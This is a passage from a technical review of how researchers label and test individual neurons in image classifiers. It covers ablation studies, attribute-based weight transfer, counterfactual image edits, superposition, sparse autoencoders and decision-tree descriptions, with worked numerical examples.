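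A neuron can be selective for an attribute but have low class selectivity. CIFAR-10, for example, has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A neuron equally active for all six animals and inactive for vehicles would detect animals perfectly, but its μ_rest would be 5/9 of its μ_max, which gives a class selectivity of only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues repeated their analysis with mutual information, which can be high for a neuron that carries information about several classes, and got similar results. But they did not measure selectivity for features such as colours or parts, and they say their findings may not extend to it.

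### Damage to single classes

Their measure of damage also combines all classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) instead recorded the change in accuracy for each class. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on objects from ImageNet and on scenes from Places.

One neuron in the AlexNet for scenes responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the class "waterfall" by 50 points. In the AlexNet for objects, removing a wheel neuron lowered accuracy most for classes of objects that have wheels as an important part.

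These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues because overall accuracy is the average over all classes. Places has 365 classes with the same number of test photographs each, so the losses for youth hostels and bedrooms lower the average by only (23 + 15) / 365 ≈ 0.1 points. Gains in other classes can offset even this and leave overall accuracy unchanged, as *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes in reviewing this work. Within a single network, Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective neurons lowered overall accuracy less but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

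The worst-hit of 365 classes will usually lose accuracy even if removing a neuron causes only random errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random mixtures of neurons. Removing a mixture lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing a single neuron did, so the concentrated damage reflects something about individual neurons. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet for scenes, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

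Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a neuron's label predicts which class loses the most accuracy when the neuron is removed. This is closer to what we want to learn from a neuron-attribute match. They described each neuron by its IoU with every concept in Network Dissection, trained a simple classifier on neurons from three networks to predict the most affected class, and tested it on neurons from two other networks. It was right 38.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for random guessing among the 365 classes. Always guessing the class that is most often the most affected would be a harder baseline to beat. Still, the concepts predicted the most affected class about as well as class selectivity did (38.1 percent), although they come from regions of images and not from the network's classes.

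A neuron can be clearly selective for one class without being important. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that selectivity and the largest loss for any class had a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective neurons were critical to a class, but many were unimportant. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units matter to most classes, some to a few and some to none.

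With a class-attribute table, a researcher can run the same kind of test for attributes. In the invented ten-class classifier, only zebra, tiger and bee are striped. If removing the "striped" neuron hurts exactly these three classes most, this confirms a prediction that had a 1 in 120 chance of coming true by accident. However, the label "partly black" would fit the result almost as well, because crow is the only other class that is partly black.

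### Twenty neurons for ski resorts

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* extends the test to groups of neurons. The network is a VGG-16 that classifies scenes into 365 categories and has 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer. For each class, Bau and his co-authors ranked these neurons by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on training photographs. They then removed groups of neurons and measured accuracy on other photographs, so that neurons ranked highly by chance would not inflate the result.

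They measured accuracy for a class as the ability to tell it from all other scenes, with equal weight on both sides, so guessing gives 50 percent. These are the results for ski resorts:

| Neurons removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| all except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

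The four most important neurons detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other classes also depend on a few neurons. On average, removing a class's 20 most important neurons lowered its accuracy to 53.0 percent, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 percentage points.

Balanced accuracy understates the loss for ski resorts. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a fall from 81.4 to 53.5 percent means that the share of ski resorts it recognises fell from about 63 percent to about 7 percent. A loss of 56 points in one class lowers the overall average by 56/365 ≈ 0.15 points. The overall loss was 0.7 points, so most of it must have come from other classes. This makes sense for neurons that detect snow or trees, which appear in many kinds of scene. The paper also reports that the neurons that best match a concept tend to be important to many classes.

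The four neurons' labels are plausible, but the researchers selected the neurons for their importance and only then looked at the labels. Many other labels, such as "sky" or "person", would also have seemed plausible for a ski resort. Zhou and colleagues' classifier is a stricter test because it predicts the class from the concepts.

More generally, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that removing a neuron only shows what happens to a network that had the neuron throughout its training. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that the results can mislead when several neurons carry the same information, and suggests that relying on removing single neurons could explain why studies of selectivity conflict. Its alternative is to add a term to the training objective that makes neurons more or less selective. This tests whether networks in general benefit from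 selective neurons, but it cannot show whether an already trained network uses its "striped" neuron.

### Building classifiers from descriptions

If a mapping between attributes and neurons is right, it should help a network recognise a new class from the class's attributes alone. Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Choose Your Neuron*, tested this with a method called Neuron Importance-Aware Weight Transfer (NIWT). It maps attributes to a neuron's importance for a class instead of to its activation. Importance is the rate at which the class's score changes with the neuron's activation:

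importance of neuron n for class c = average over positions of ∂(score of c) / ∂(activation of n)

For a neuron with a single position, an importance of 2 means that raising the activation by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.2. The importances were fairly stable within a class. In a VGG16 trained on animals, neurons' importance rankings had an average correlation of 0.817 between photographs of the same class and 0.076 between photographs of different classes.

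NIWT has three steps:

1. Run photographs of the seen classes through the network and compute the importance of every neuron in one layer.
2. Fit a linear mapping that predicts these importances from each class's attributes.
3. Use the mapping to predict the importances for an unseen class, add an output unit for that class, and adjust the unit's weights until the neurons have the predicted importances.

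In a network with two neurons, for example, the mapping might learn that "striped" adds importances of (2, 0) and "has hooves" adds (0, 1). The unseen class zebra has both attributes, so its predicted importances are (2, 1). If a single layer of weights connects the neurons to the classes, importance is proportional to weight, and NIWT gives the zebra's two weights a ratio of 2 to 1. VGG16 has further layers in between, so NIWT has to search for suitable weights. It also keeps them close to the average weights of the seen classes. Otherwise, a new class might score too high or too low simply because of the size of its weights.

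The third step needs images to compute importances, but they don't have to show the unseen class. Selvaraju and colleagues used random ImageNet photographs. Even images of random noise worked to some extent.

They tested NIWT on Animals with Attributes 2, a version of the animal dataset with 37,322 photographs, and on the CUB bird dataset, which has 312 attributes. People supplied these attributes, but rows of a table from ConceptNet could replace them. None of the unseen classes appears in ImageNet, on which the networks were pretrained, a safeguard that Ozeki and Okatani's zero-shot test lacked.

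The next table gives the harmonic mean of the accuracies on seen and unseen classes, in percent. The other methods, ALE and Deep Embedding, learn to compare a network's image features directly with class descriptions. "Fixed" means that only the final weights could be trained further on the seen classes, while "fine-tuned" means that all layers could.

| Network | Animals: NIWT | Animals: best other | Birds: NIWT | Birds: best other |
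|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, fixed | 27.5 | 42.3 | 17.3 | 34.4 |
| ResNet101, fine-tuned | 40.5 | 34.9 | 27.7 | 34.5 |
| VGG16, fixed | 36.1 | 42.6 | 26.7 | 31.6 |
| VGG16, fine-tuned | 48.1 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 36.0 |

NIWT scores best in only three of the eight comparisons, although these include the highest score on each dataset. The comparisons somewhat favour the other methods, because Selvaraju and colleagues used the test images to choose the settings for those methods.

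Comparing NIWT with random guessing is enough to show that its mapping from descriptions to neurons carries information. With the fine-tuned VGG16, NIWT reached 35.3 percent accuracy on unseen animals, with all 50 classes as possible answers, and 31.5 percent on unseen birds, with all 200. Random guessing would reach 2 and 0.5 percent. The network had no training photographs of the unseen classes, so the mapping must have supplied useful information.

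But the mapping can be useful even if it is wrong about individual attributes, because an unseen animal that resembles a seen one would still get suitable weights. With 85 attributes and only 40 seen animals, many linear mappings fit the seen animals equally well. Here too, the fit can't separate the effects of attributes that apply to the same seen animals. To test a single attribute, a researcher could delete "stripes" from the zebra's description and repeat the third step. If the mapping is right about stripes, the network should then confuse zebras with horses more often.

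The mapping seems to be the weak point of the method. Its predictions for held-out classes had average rank correlations of only 0.2 to 0.5 with the actual importances. The third step is robust to noise. When Selvaraju and colleagues gave it the correct importances plus noise ten times as large, it still recovered weights almost as accurate as the originals. The choice of layer also matters. On the animals, the harmonic mean was 48.1 with the last convolutional layer, 39.3 with an earlier one, and only 1 with the last hidden layer.

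A second mapping, from importances back to attributes, gives each neuron a name. The published examples look sensible for birds that the network classified correctly, but in some of the misclassified examples, the neurons were active on a yellowish area instead of the specific body part. A neuron named after a yellow throat may therefore respond to yellow anywhere.

### Red or round?

Neither removing neurons nor transferring a match shows which attribute a neuron responds to. If a network gets worse at recognising tomatoes without its "red" neuron, that neuron helps it recognise them, but it may be detecting their round shape rather than their colour.

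A two-by-two test separates the two attributes. The researcher edits each photograph of a tomato to produce four versions: red and round, red and long, green and round, and green and long. For each version, the researcher records the neuron's activation and the network's score for "tomato". The effects of colour and shape on either measure are

colour effect = (red round + red long − green round − green long) / 2

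shape effect = (red round + green round − red long − green long) / 2

These are possible results for the neuron's activation:

| Red, round | Red, long | Green, round | Green, long | Colour effect | Shape effect | Label supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | red |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | round |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | red and round together |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | red or round |
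| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | neither |

The two effects are the same whether the neuron responds to "red and round together" or to "red or round", so a researcher should report all four values. In the last case, the neuron may respond to something that none of the edits changed, such as the tomato's shine or the kitchen behind it.

The score for "tomato" shows whether the network relies on the attribute:

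| Activation depends on | "Tomato" score depends on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| colour | colour | "red" fits the neuron, and the network may use red through it |
| colour | shape only | "red" fits the neuron, but the network does not rely on red for tomatoes |
| shape | shape | "round" fits the neuron, and the network may use roundness through it |
| shape | colour only | "red" is the wrong label, and the network uses red through other neurons |
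| neither | colour or shape | neither label fits, and the network uses other neurons |

Even when the activation and the score both depend on colour, colour may affect the score through other neurons. The researcher can check this by setting the neuron to zero and running the edited images again. If changing the tomato from red to green lowers the score by 3 points with the neuron and by 1 point without it, about 2 points of the effect depend on the neuron. If the score still falls by 3 points, other neurons can produce the whole effect, although this neuron may be one of several that have the same effect.

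The edits need controls, because an image editor may change the texture or background along with the colour. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an editor to remove an object from each of 500 images, and also ran the same images through the editor with an instruction to preserve their content. Removing the object shifted the tested model's answer probabilities by about 0.06 more than the control edit did, on a scale from 0 to 1, so editing artefacts alone did not explain the shifts. For the tomatoes, the equivalent control is to have the editor reproduce the red, round version. Using several colours also helps, since green tomatoes are common and the network may have learned to recognise them.

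### Edited images and patches in recent studies

Some recent experiments edit images and record the neuron's activation. *LINE* includes one on a ResNet50, in which an image generator removed the object named by the neuron's label from scene photographs. Removing a volcano and a steam train lowered the activations of the corresponding neurons to near zero. Altering or removing a barometer had a smaller effect. The researchers acknowledge that the generator sometimes fails to remove the object or adds artefacts, which makes a failed test hard to interpret. The experiment supports the labels on the examples shown, but it does not record the network's predictions. Removing a whole steam train also removes its colour, shape and smoke, so this kind of edit cannot test any one attribute separately.

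*Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tests neurons in the image encoder of CLIP, the vision-language model behind CLIP-Dissect, with an edit that changes only colour. It compares each neuron's activation on the 100 image patches that activate it most with its activation on greyscale copies. A large drop in activation means that the neuron depends on colour, and a small one means that shape or pattern is enough. This covers the colour half of the two-by-two test, though it doesn't show which colour matters. Because CLIP also learned from text, a neuron labelled "red" might respond to the written word, so the study also uses Stroop images, in which a colour word can appear in ink of a different colour.

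Swapping patches also keeps most of the image unchanged. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) first sorts the patches that activate a neuron into clusters, then replaces a patch in an image with one from the same cluster, from the neuron's other cluster or from an unrelated neuron. Patches from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15 relative to the neuron's typical range, and the other replacements lowered it. Another control, which changed a different part of the image, confirmed that image changes in general did not cause the effect.

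Such tests can show that a label leaves out part of what a neuron responds to. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied features that a second network extracts from CLIP's activations. One feature was active on open mouths, but only when the picture also contained eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" describes it better than "open mouth". They traced each activation back to the patches that caused it. Inserting those patches restored the activation better than inserting the patches where the feature was most active.

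Other experiments record the prediction. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) changes concepts inside the network, which avoids the artefacts of image editing. The network classified one photograph as a driveway with 69 percent confidence. Removing the road from the network's internal representation did not change the prediction, but replacing the road with a building changed it to "apartment building" with 22 percent confidence. Removing the photograph's building did not change the prediction either, but replacing the building with an airplane changed it to "runway" with 57 percent confidence. These results show why a researcher should add a missing attribute as well as remove a present one, but they come from only one photograph, and the edits change whole concepts, to which many neurons may contribute.

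*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, a language model that automates the search for attributes that influence a prediction. SAIA proposes an attribute, generates and edits images to test it, and revises the proposal if the scores don't fit. For one model, SAIA's first explanation was that the score for teddy bears depended on educational settings. It revised this explanation after new images showed that scores were highest when a child was interacting with the bear.

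The correct answer is usually unknown in such tests, so Li and colleagues built 130 models that each depend on a known attribute, such as a bus detector that gives lower scores to buses that aren't red. SAIA's explanations predicted these models' scores better than explanations from three simpler methods did. SAIA also found unexpected dependencies in existing models. For example, the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These tests treat each model as a whole, so they support claims about its predictions but not about any neuron's label.

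Li and colleagues also built ten models that depend on two attributes. Five require both attributes. For example, one bench detector responds fully only to wooden benches on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes in 80 percent of these cases. For the other five models, either attribute is enough, and SAIA identified both in only 20 percent of cases, probably because it stopped after finding one. A two-by-two test would reveal the second attribute, because it includes a metal bench on a beach as well as a wooden bench elsewhere.

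## When an attribute is spread over many neurons

Matching one neuron at a time works best if each attribute has its own neuron, but there are usually too few neurons for that. The last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 has 512 neurons, while photographs show thousands of different objects, parts, colours and materials. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, conclude from such a count that networks must represent at least some concepts by combinations of neurons, in which case a single neuron may be the wrong thing to label.

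### Three colours in two neurons

Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes superposition as one possible cause, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The layer then represents each feature as a direction, a fixed pattern of activations across several neurons, and these directions overlap.

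*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two neurons that represent three colours. Before the step that replaces negative values with zero, the directions are (1, 0) for red, (−0.5, 0.87) for green and (−0.5, −0.87) for blue. If several colours are present, their directions add up. A colour's score is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number in that colour's direction.

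| Colours present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Red score | Green score | Blue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| green | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| red, green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| red, blue | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| green, blue | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one or two colours are present, they are exactly the ones with positive scores. When all three are present, their directions cancel out, and the activations are the same as for no colour. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. For larger layers with well-spread directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the number of features that can be present at once grows roughly with the square root of the number of neurons if every combination has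 to be readable. If features occur at random and it is enough for nearly all combinations to be readable, this number can grow almost in proportion to the number of neurons.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks trained on artificial data, for example with five features and two dimensions. According to *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which builds on that work, sparser inputs led to more superposition, and the networks could contain both polysemantic neurons and neurons with a single meaning. Many visual attributes are also sparse, since most photographs show no stripes, wheels or horns.

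### What a single label hides

Suppose a researcher matches the two neurons to the three colours, using the six pictures with one or two colours and counting a neuron as active above zero. Neuron 1 is active for exactly the three pictures with red, so "red" gets a Jaccard index of 1. Neuron 2 is active for two of the three pictures with green and no others, so "green" gets 2/3. The highest Jaccard index for "blue" is only 1/5, with neuron 1. The researcher would probably conclude that the layer doesn't represent blue, although the blue score correctly shows whether blue is present in each of the six pictures.

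One-label matching can also hide part of what a polysemantic neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron is active for 16 classes, ten of them striped and the other six with wheels, and the table has no other classes with these attributes. "Striped" scores 10/16 = 0.63 and "has wheels" scores 6/16 = 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron is labeled only "striped", which omits the wheels. A neuron that responds to four unrelated attributes, with five classes each, scores only 5/20 = 0.25 for each attribute. It gets no label and looks uninterpretable, even though each attribute is simple. A logical combination such as "striped OR has wheels" can describe such neurons, but finding one requires a much larger search.

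### Predicting 25 attributes from AlexNet

Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem (2015), in *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks*, measured how much of a network they needed to predict an attribute. They used 9,600 photographs with labels for 25 attributes, including "striped", "furry", "red" and "round", and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They counted every position in a channel as a separate node, which gives about 660,000, although the network has only about 10,600 neurons as this report defines them.

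For each attribute, Escorcia and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the nodes, with a limit on the total size of the weights that forces most of them to zero. With about 3,000 nodes, the average AUC was 51 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, though they call this quite high. The AUC levelled off close to perfect at roughly 7,900 nodes, about 1.2 percent of the total, but they measured this on the photographs used to fit the weights. Nearly 8,000 weights, chosen from 660,000 candidates, could fit 9,600 yes-or-no labels closely even if the nodes carried no information about the attribute.

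Their test on new photographs is more informative. The table compares the sparse weighted sums with linear classifiers that use all the nodes in one late layer.

| Attributes | AUC, sparse nodes from all layers | AUC, best of three late layers |
|---|---|---|
| colour (11) | 90.5% | 89.6% |
| texture (8) | 87.7% | 85.5% |
| pattern (2) | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| shape (4) | 88.8% | 90.9% |
| all 25 | 89.0% | 87.7% |

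The network clearly carries information about attributes it was not trained on. But a "sparse" selection can still include thousands of nodes, and it did better than a single late layer only for colours and textures. After adjusting for layer size, over 60 percent of the selected nodes were in the last three layers, though colours such as blue and orange also depended on earlier layers.

Attributes that often occur together, such as "furry" and "brown", tended to share nodes. Escorcia and colleagues suggest that the network encodes such attributes together for efficiency. A simpler explanation is that the same photographs have both labels, so similar weights fit both.

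They also set the selected nodes for all 25 attributes to zero. This lowered top-5 accuracy more than removing the same number of random nodes from each layer did, sometimes by over 20 points more. The control is fairly weak, because nodes that help predict anything are probably more active than random ones. Nodes selected to predict shuffled attribute labels would be a stricter control.

The damage to particular classes is better evidence. Removing the nodes for "black", "brown" and "furry" hurt classification of indris and Chesapeake Bay retrievers most, while classification of bathtubs and chains was unaffected or improved slightly. Removing the nodes for "green", "red", "orange" and "yellow" hurt classification of butternut squash and pomegranates most. But the American chameleon, a lizard that is usually green, was among the least affected classes.

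### One filter or many

Fong and Vedaldi compared single neurons directly with combinations, using the labelled regions of Broden. For each concept, their method learns a weight for every neuron in a layer, and the resulting list of weights is the concept's direction. A position in the image counts as showing the concept if

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ > 0

Each a is 1 where the neuron's activation exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. As in Network Dissection, the threshold is set so that the top 0.5 percent of the neuron's activations exceed it. In a second task, the method predicts only whether the concept is somewhere in the image, using each neuron's average activation without a threshold. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one set of images and tested them on another. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single neuron in AlexNet.

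| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| finding the region | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| recognising the concept in an image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

In layer 5, the single neuron found the region better for almost a quarter of the concepts. Fong and Vedaldi report that most of these had fewer than 100 training images or covered less than 1 percent of an image. That makes it hard to learn good weights, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that those concepts have clean neurons.

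The number of neurons needed depends on the type of concept. Performance at finding regions peaked at eight neurons for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The threshold explains part of this difference, because it leaves each neuron active on only 0.5 percent of positions. An average colour covers about 9 percent of all pixels, so at least 18 neurons are needed to cover its area. Recognising a concept in an image involves no threshold, but most types of concept needed about 50 neurons for this task, which still suggests that concepts are spread over many neurons.

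A single neuron can also match several concepts. About 15 percent of the neurons in layer 1 were the best match for at least 20 concepts each. Some sharing is unavoidable, because layer 1 of this version of AlexNet has only 64 neurons to match with 682 concepts. A more convincing example is a layer 5 neuron that responds to the torsos of sheep, cows and horses. It looks polysemantic when labeled with animal names, but it may have the single meaning "torso of a farm animal", for which Broden has no label.

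The learned directions contain information about attributes. When Fong and Vedaldi took the direction for "grass", subtracted "green" and added "blue", the closest concept was "sky". The similarity was only 0.17, where 1 means identical directions, so the result is only a hint of how colours relate to objects and shouldn't be taken literally.

### Neurons shared across a hierarchy

*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) looks for neurons that help detect concepts at several levels of WordNet's hierarchy, such as "canine", "mammal" and "animal". The method doesn't need outlined regions. It first finds the positions in a layer that most influence the network's output for a concept. It then trains a linear classifier to separate these positions from those for other concepts and from the background. Finally, it estimates each neuron's contribution with a Shapley value, which is the average change in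 the classifier's output when the neuron is added to random groups of other neurons. A neuron that helps only in combination with others can therefore get a high value.

In a late 512-neuron layer of a VGG-19, neuron 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network learned the hierarchy from class labels alone. But each of these concepts includes the next, and ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a neuron that responded only to dogs could contribute to all five. Testing neuron 445 on mammals other than dogs, and on animals other than mammals, would show how general it is.

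Neuron 199 is harder to explain this way because it contributed to both "bird" and "car". When Wang and colleagues applied the bird classifier to photographs of cars, it highlighted the wheels. The neuron may respond to unrelated things, or to a rounded shape that a bird's body shares with a wheel. If it responds to the shape, the attribute "round" would describe it better than either category. HINT can't assign that label because its hierarchy contains no shapes.

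Wang and colleagues checked the contributions by using only the top-ranked neurons to locate birds in the CUB photographs. In a VGG16 layer, the top 10 percent of neurons located 66.6 percent of the birds correctly, and the top 80 percent did no better (64.8 percent). In ResNet50, the same increase in neurons raised accuracy from 60.2 to 80.2 percent. Concepts therefore seem to be spread over more neurons in ResNet50 than in VGG16, so a single-neuron label probably misses more in ResNet50.

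### Learned directions and sparse autoencoders

A researcher studying a particular attribute can learn a direction for it, as Fong and Vedaldi did. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses a compromise as a baseline, restricting the direction to 16 neurons. Learning a direction requires labeled examples with and without the attribute. A class-attribute table can supply the labels, but the learned direction then can't separate attributes that belong to the same classes.

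Sparse autoencoders don't need attribute labels for training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations after rewriting them as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one image. In its simplest form, with v for the activations and f for the features, it computes

f = max(0, E(v − b))

v′ = Df + b

and training minimises

|v − v′|² + λ × (sum of the features)

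E, D and b are learned numbers. The first term penalises differences between the activations and their reconstruction v′, and the second penalises features that aren't zero. In the colour example, an ideal autoencoder would turn the activations (0.5, 0.87) into the features (1, 1, 0), for red and green. The researcher would still have to find out what each feature means, using the same matching and testing as for a neuron.

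This approach suits vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of activations. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on randomly sampled patch activations and treats the resulting features as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applies the method to the vision transformer DINOv2 and reports that the features remain competitive on images that differ from the training data.

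### Whether attributes fit these features better

The clearest comparison of autoencoder features with raw neurons is in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which studies the vision transformer in CLIP. It scores each unit by how similar the images that activate it are, averaging similarity over all pairs of images and weighting each pair by how strongly both images activate the unit. The best raw neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the type and size of the autoencoder.

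The gap is partly due to how the score weights pairs of images. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images activate a raw neuron at 1, after rescaling to between 0 and 1, and the other 980 activate it at 0.5. Even if the 20 images were identical and no other pair of images had anything in common, the score would be about 0.0015, because nearly all the weight belongs to other pairs. If the other 980 activations were zero, as is typical of a sparse feature, the score would be 1. The images that most activate a raw neuron could therefore be quite consistent despite its low score.

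In a user study, people saw the top 16 images for each of two units and chose the more consistent set. Their choices matched the score in 79 percent of cases, and in 93.5 percent when the two scores were furthest apart. This supports the score as a measure of consistency, but similar images can share many attributes. A feature that responds only to parrots would score highly whether the right label is "parrot", "colourful" or "has a beak".

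Some examples of attributes are encouraging. One of the CLIP features appears to represent polka dots. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a feature whose top images show birds with white throats and black eyes, from more than one class. A search for attributes needs features like this, which don't simply repeat a class name. But these examples can't show how often an attribute fits a feature, or whether it fits a feature better than it fits a neuron.

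*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier evaluations and warns that learned features are not guaranteed to match human concepts. It proposes scoring features against human-annotated attributes and allows several features to match one attribute together. This matters if an autoencoder has separate features for the stripes of zebras, tigers and shirts. If each feature covers a different third of the striped images and nothing else, each has an IoU of 0.33 with "striped", but the three together have an IoU of 1.

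Current evidence suggests that autoencoder features are more consistent than raw neurons, but it doesn't establish that attribute labels fit them better. A fair test would also need to correct for the number of features. With 278 attributes, 1,024 neurons give about 285,000 possible pairs, while an autoencoder with 64 times as many features gives about 18 million, so more good matches will occur by chance.

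### Decision trees as definitions

In 2025, d'Aquin and Klochko, in *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability*, proposed a way to compare raw neurons and other units against the same knowledge graph. They describe a unit with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the properties of an example. Their experiments use text and materials, not images. The procedure for each unit is:

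1. Take the 20 examples that activate the unit most and the 20 that activate it least.
2. Look up each example in the knowledge graph and collect its properties, including those of entities it is linked to. Drop properties with values missing for over half of the examples, and replace other missing values with zero.
3. Build a small decision tree that uses these properties to separate the two groups.

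The tree defines the unit, and its accuracy measures how well the graph can describe the unit. For images, a tree could capture both meanings of the neuron that responds to stripes and wheels by first checking whether the class is striped and, if not, whether it has wheels.

The first experiment uses a language model that predicts from painters' biographies whether a major museum exhibits their work. The properties come from DBpedia, a knowledge graph built from Wikipedia. One unit's tree mainly picks out painters of socialist realism, with further questions about the period and Romania. It is 92.5 percent accurate. Another unit's tree mainly separates Italian from Spanish painters and is 95 percent accurate.

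These two units come from a self-organizing map, which groups similar activation patterns. The map has 25 units in a five-by-five grid, each with its own typical pattern. For every example, training finds the unit with the most similar pattern and moves the patterns of that unit and its neighbours closer to the example's. Unlike a feature of a sparse autoencoder, which stands for a direction, a unit of the map stands for a cluster of examples.

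In the second experiment, a network called MEGNet predicts the energy released or absorbed when a material forms from its atoms. The knowledge graph lists physical properties of materials and their chemical elements. D'Aquin and Klochko compared the three kinds of unit in seven layers, using trees with a single question. The table gives the average accuracy of the best 16 trees.

| Layer | Raw neurons | Self-organizing map | Sparse autoencoder |
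|---|---|---|---|
| block 0, activation | 74.3% | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| block 1, node function | 74.3% | 84.7% | 79.5% |
| block 1, state function | 81.4% | 86.8% | 82.0% |
| block 2, node function | 74.3% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| block 2, state function | 80.9% | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| output, first tested layer | 77.8% | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| output, last tested layer | 74.4% | 77.9% | 78.8% |
| average | 76.8% | 84.1% | 80.4% |

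Raw neurons did worst in every layer. The trees for neurons and autoencoder features often tested electron affinity, a property of the elements that plausibly relates to the energy the network predicts. The trees for the maps more often tested the number of elements in the material.

The size of the differences is uncertain. The autoencoder has three times as many units as the layer it rewrites, so taking the best 16 favours it over raw neurons. In a layer with 16 neurons, for example, all 16 would be compared with the best 16 of the autoencoder's 48 features.

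D'Aquin and Klochko also appear to have measured accuracy on the same 40 examples they used to build the trees. With 100 unrelated properties, each true of a random half of the examples, the best single question would get at least 29 of 40 right about half the time. That is 72.5 percent, close to the 74.3 percent for raw neurons in three of the layers. Testing the trees on new examples, and repeating the procedure with randomly chosen groups of 20, would show how much of each score is due to chance.

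D'Aquin and Klochko point out that a poor score can mean either that a unit has no clear meaning or that the graph lacks the right property. The same is true of a neuron that matches no attribute in a class-attribute table. The images that activate the neuron can help show which explanation is right, and may suggest an attribute to add.

### Why label single neurons at all

Neurons are already part of the network, so labelling them requires no further training. An autoencoder needs a large set of activations and choices about its size and sparsity, and it loses information. In the CLIP experiments, its features explained 66.8 percent of the variation in the activations with an average of 20 active features per image, and 31.3 percent with one. D'Aquin and Klochko also found robust autoencoders harder to train than self-organizing maps. Learning directions takes fewer resources than training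 an autoencoder, but the directions only cover attributes the researcher already has in mind.

*Toy Models of Superposition* reports that some of the neurons its researchers had studied each respond cleanly to a single feature, though such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Bau and colleagues found that random mixtures of AlexNet's neurons matched far fewer concepts than the original neurons did, which would be surprising if neurons were no more meaningful than other directions in activation space.

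Single-neuron labels can help to find a combination. Fong and Vedaldi compared each neuron's IoU with its weight in the learned direction, counting negative weights as zero. In layer 5, the two were significantly correlated for 82 percent of concepts. A researcher can start with single neurons and keep the labels that have both high precision and high recall on new images. If several neurons match "striped" only moderately well, they are good candidates for a combined direction, which the researcher can test on stripes that each neuron misses.
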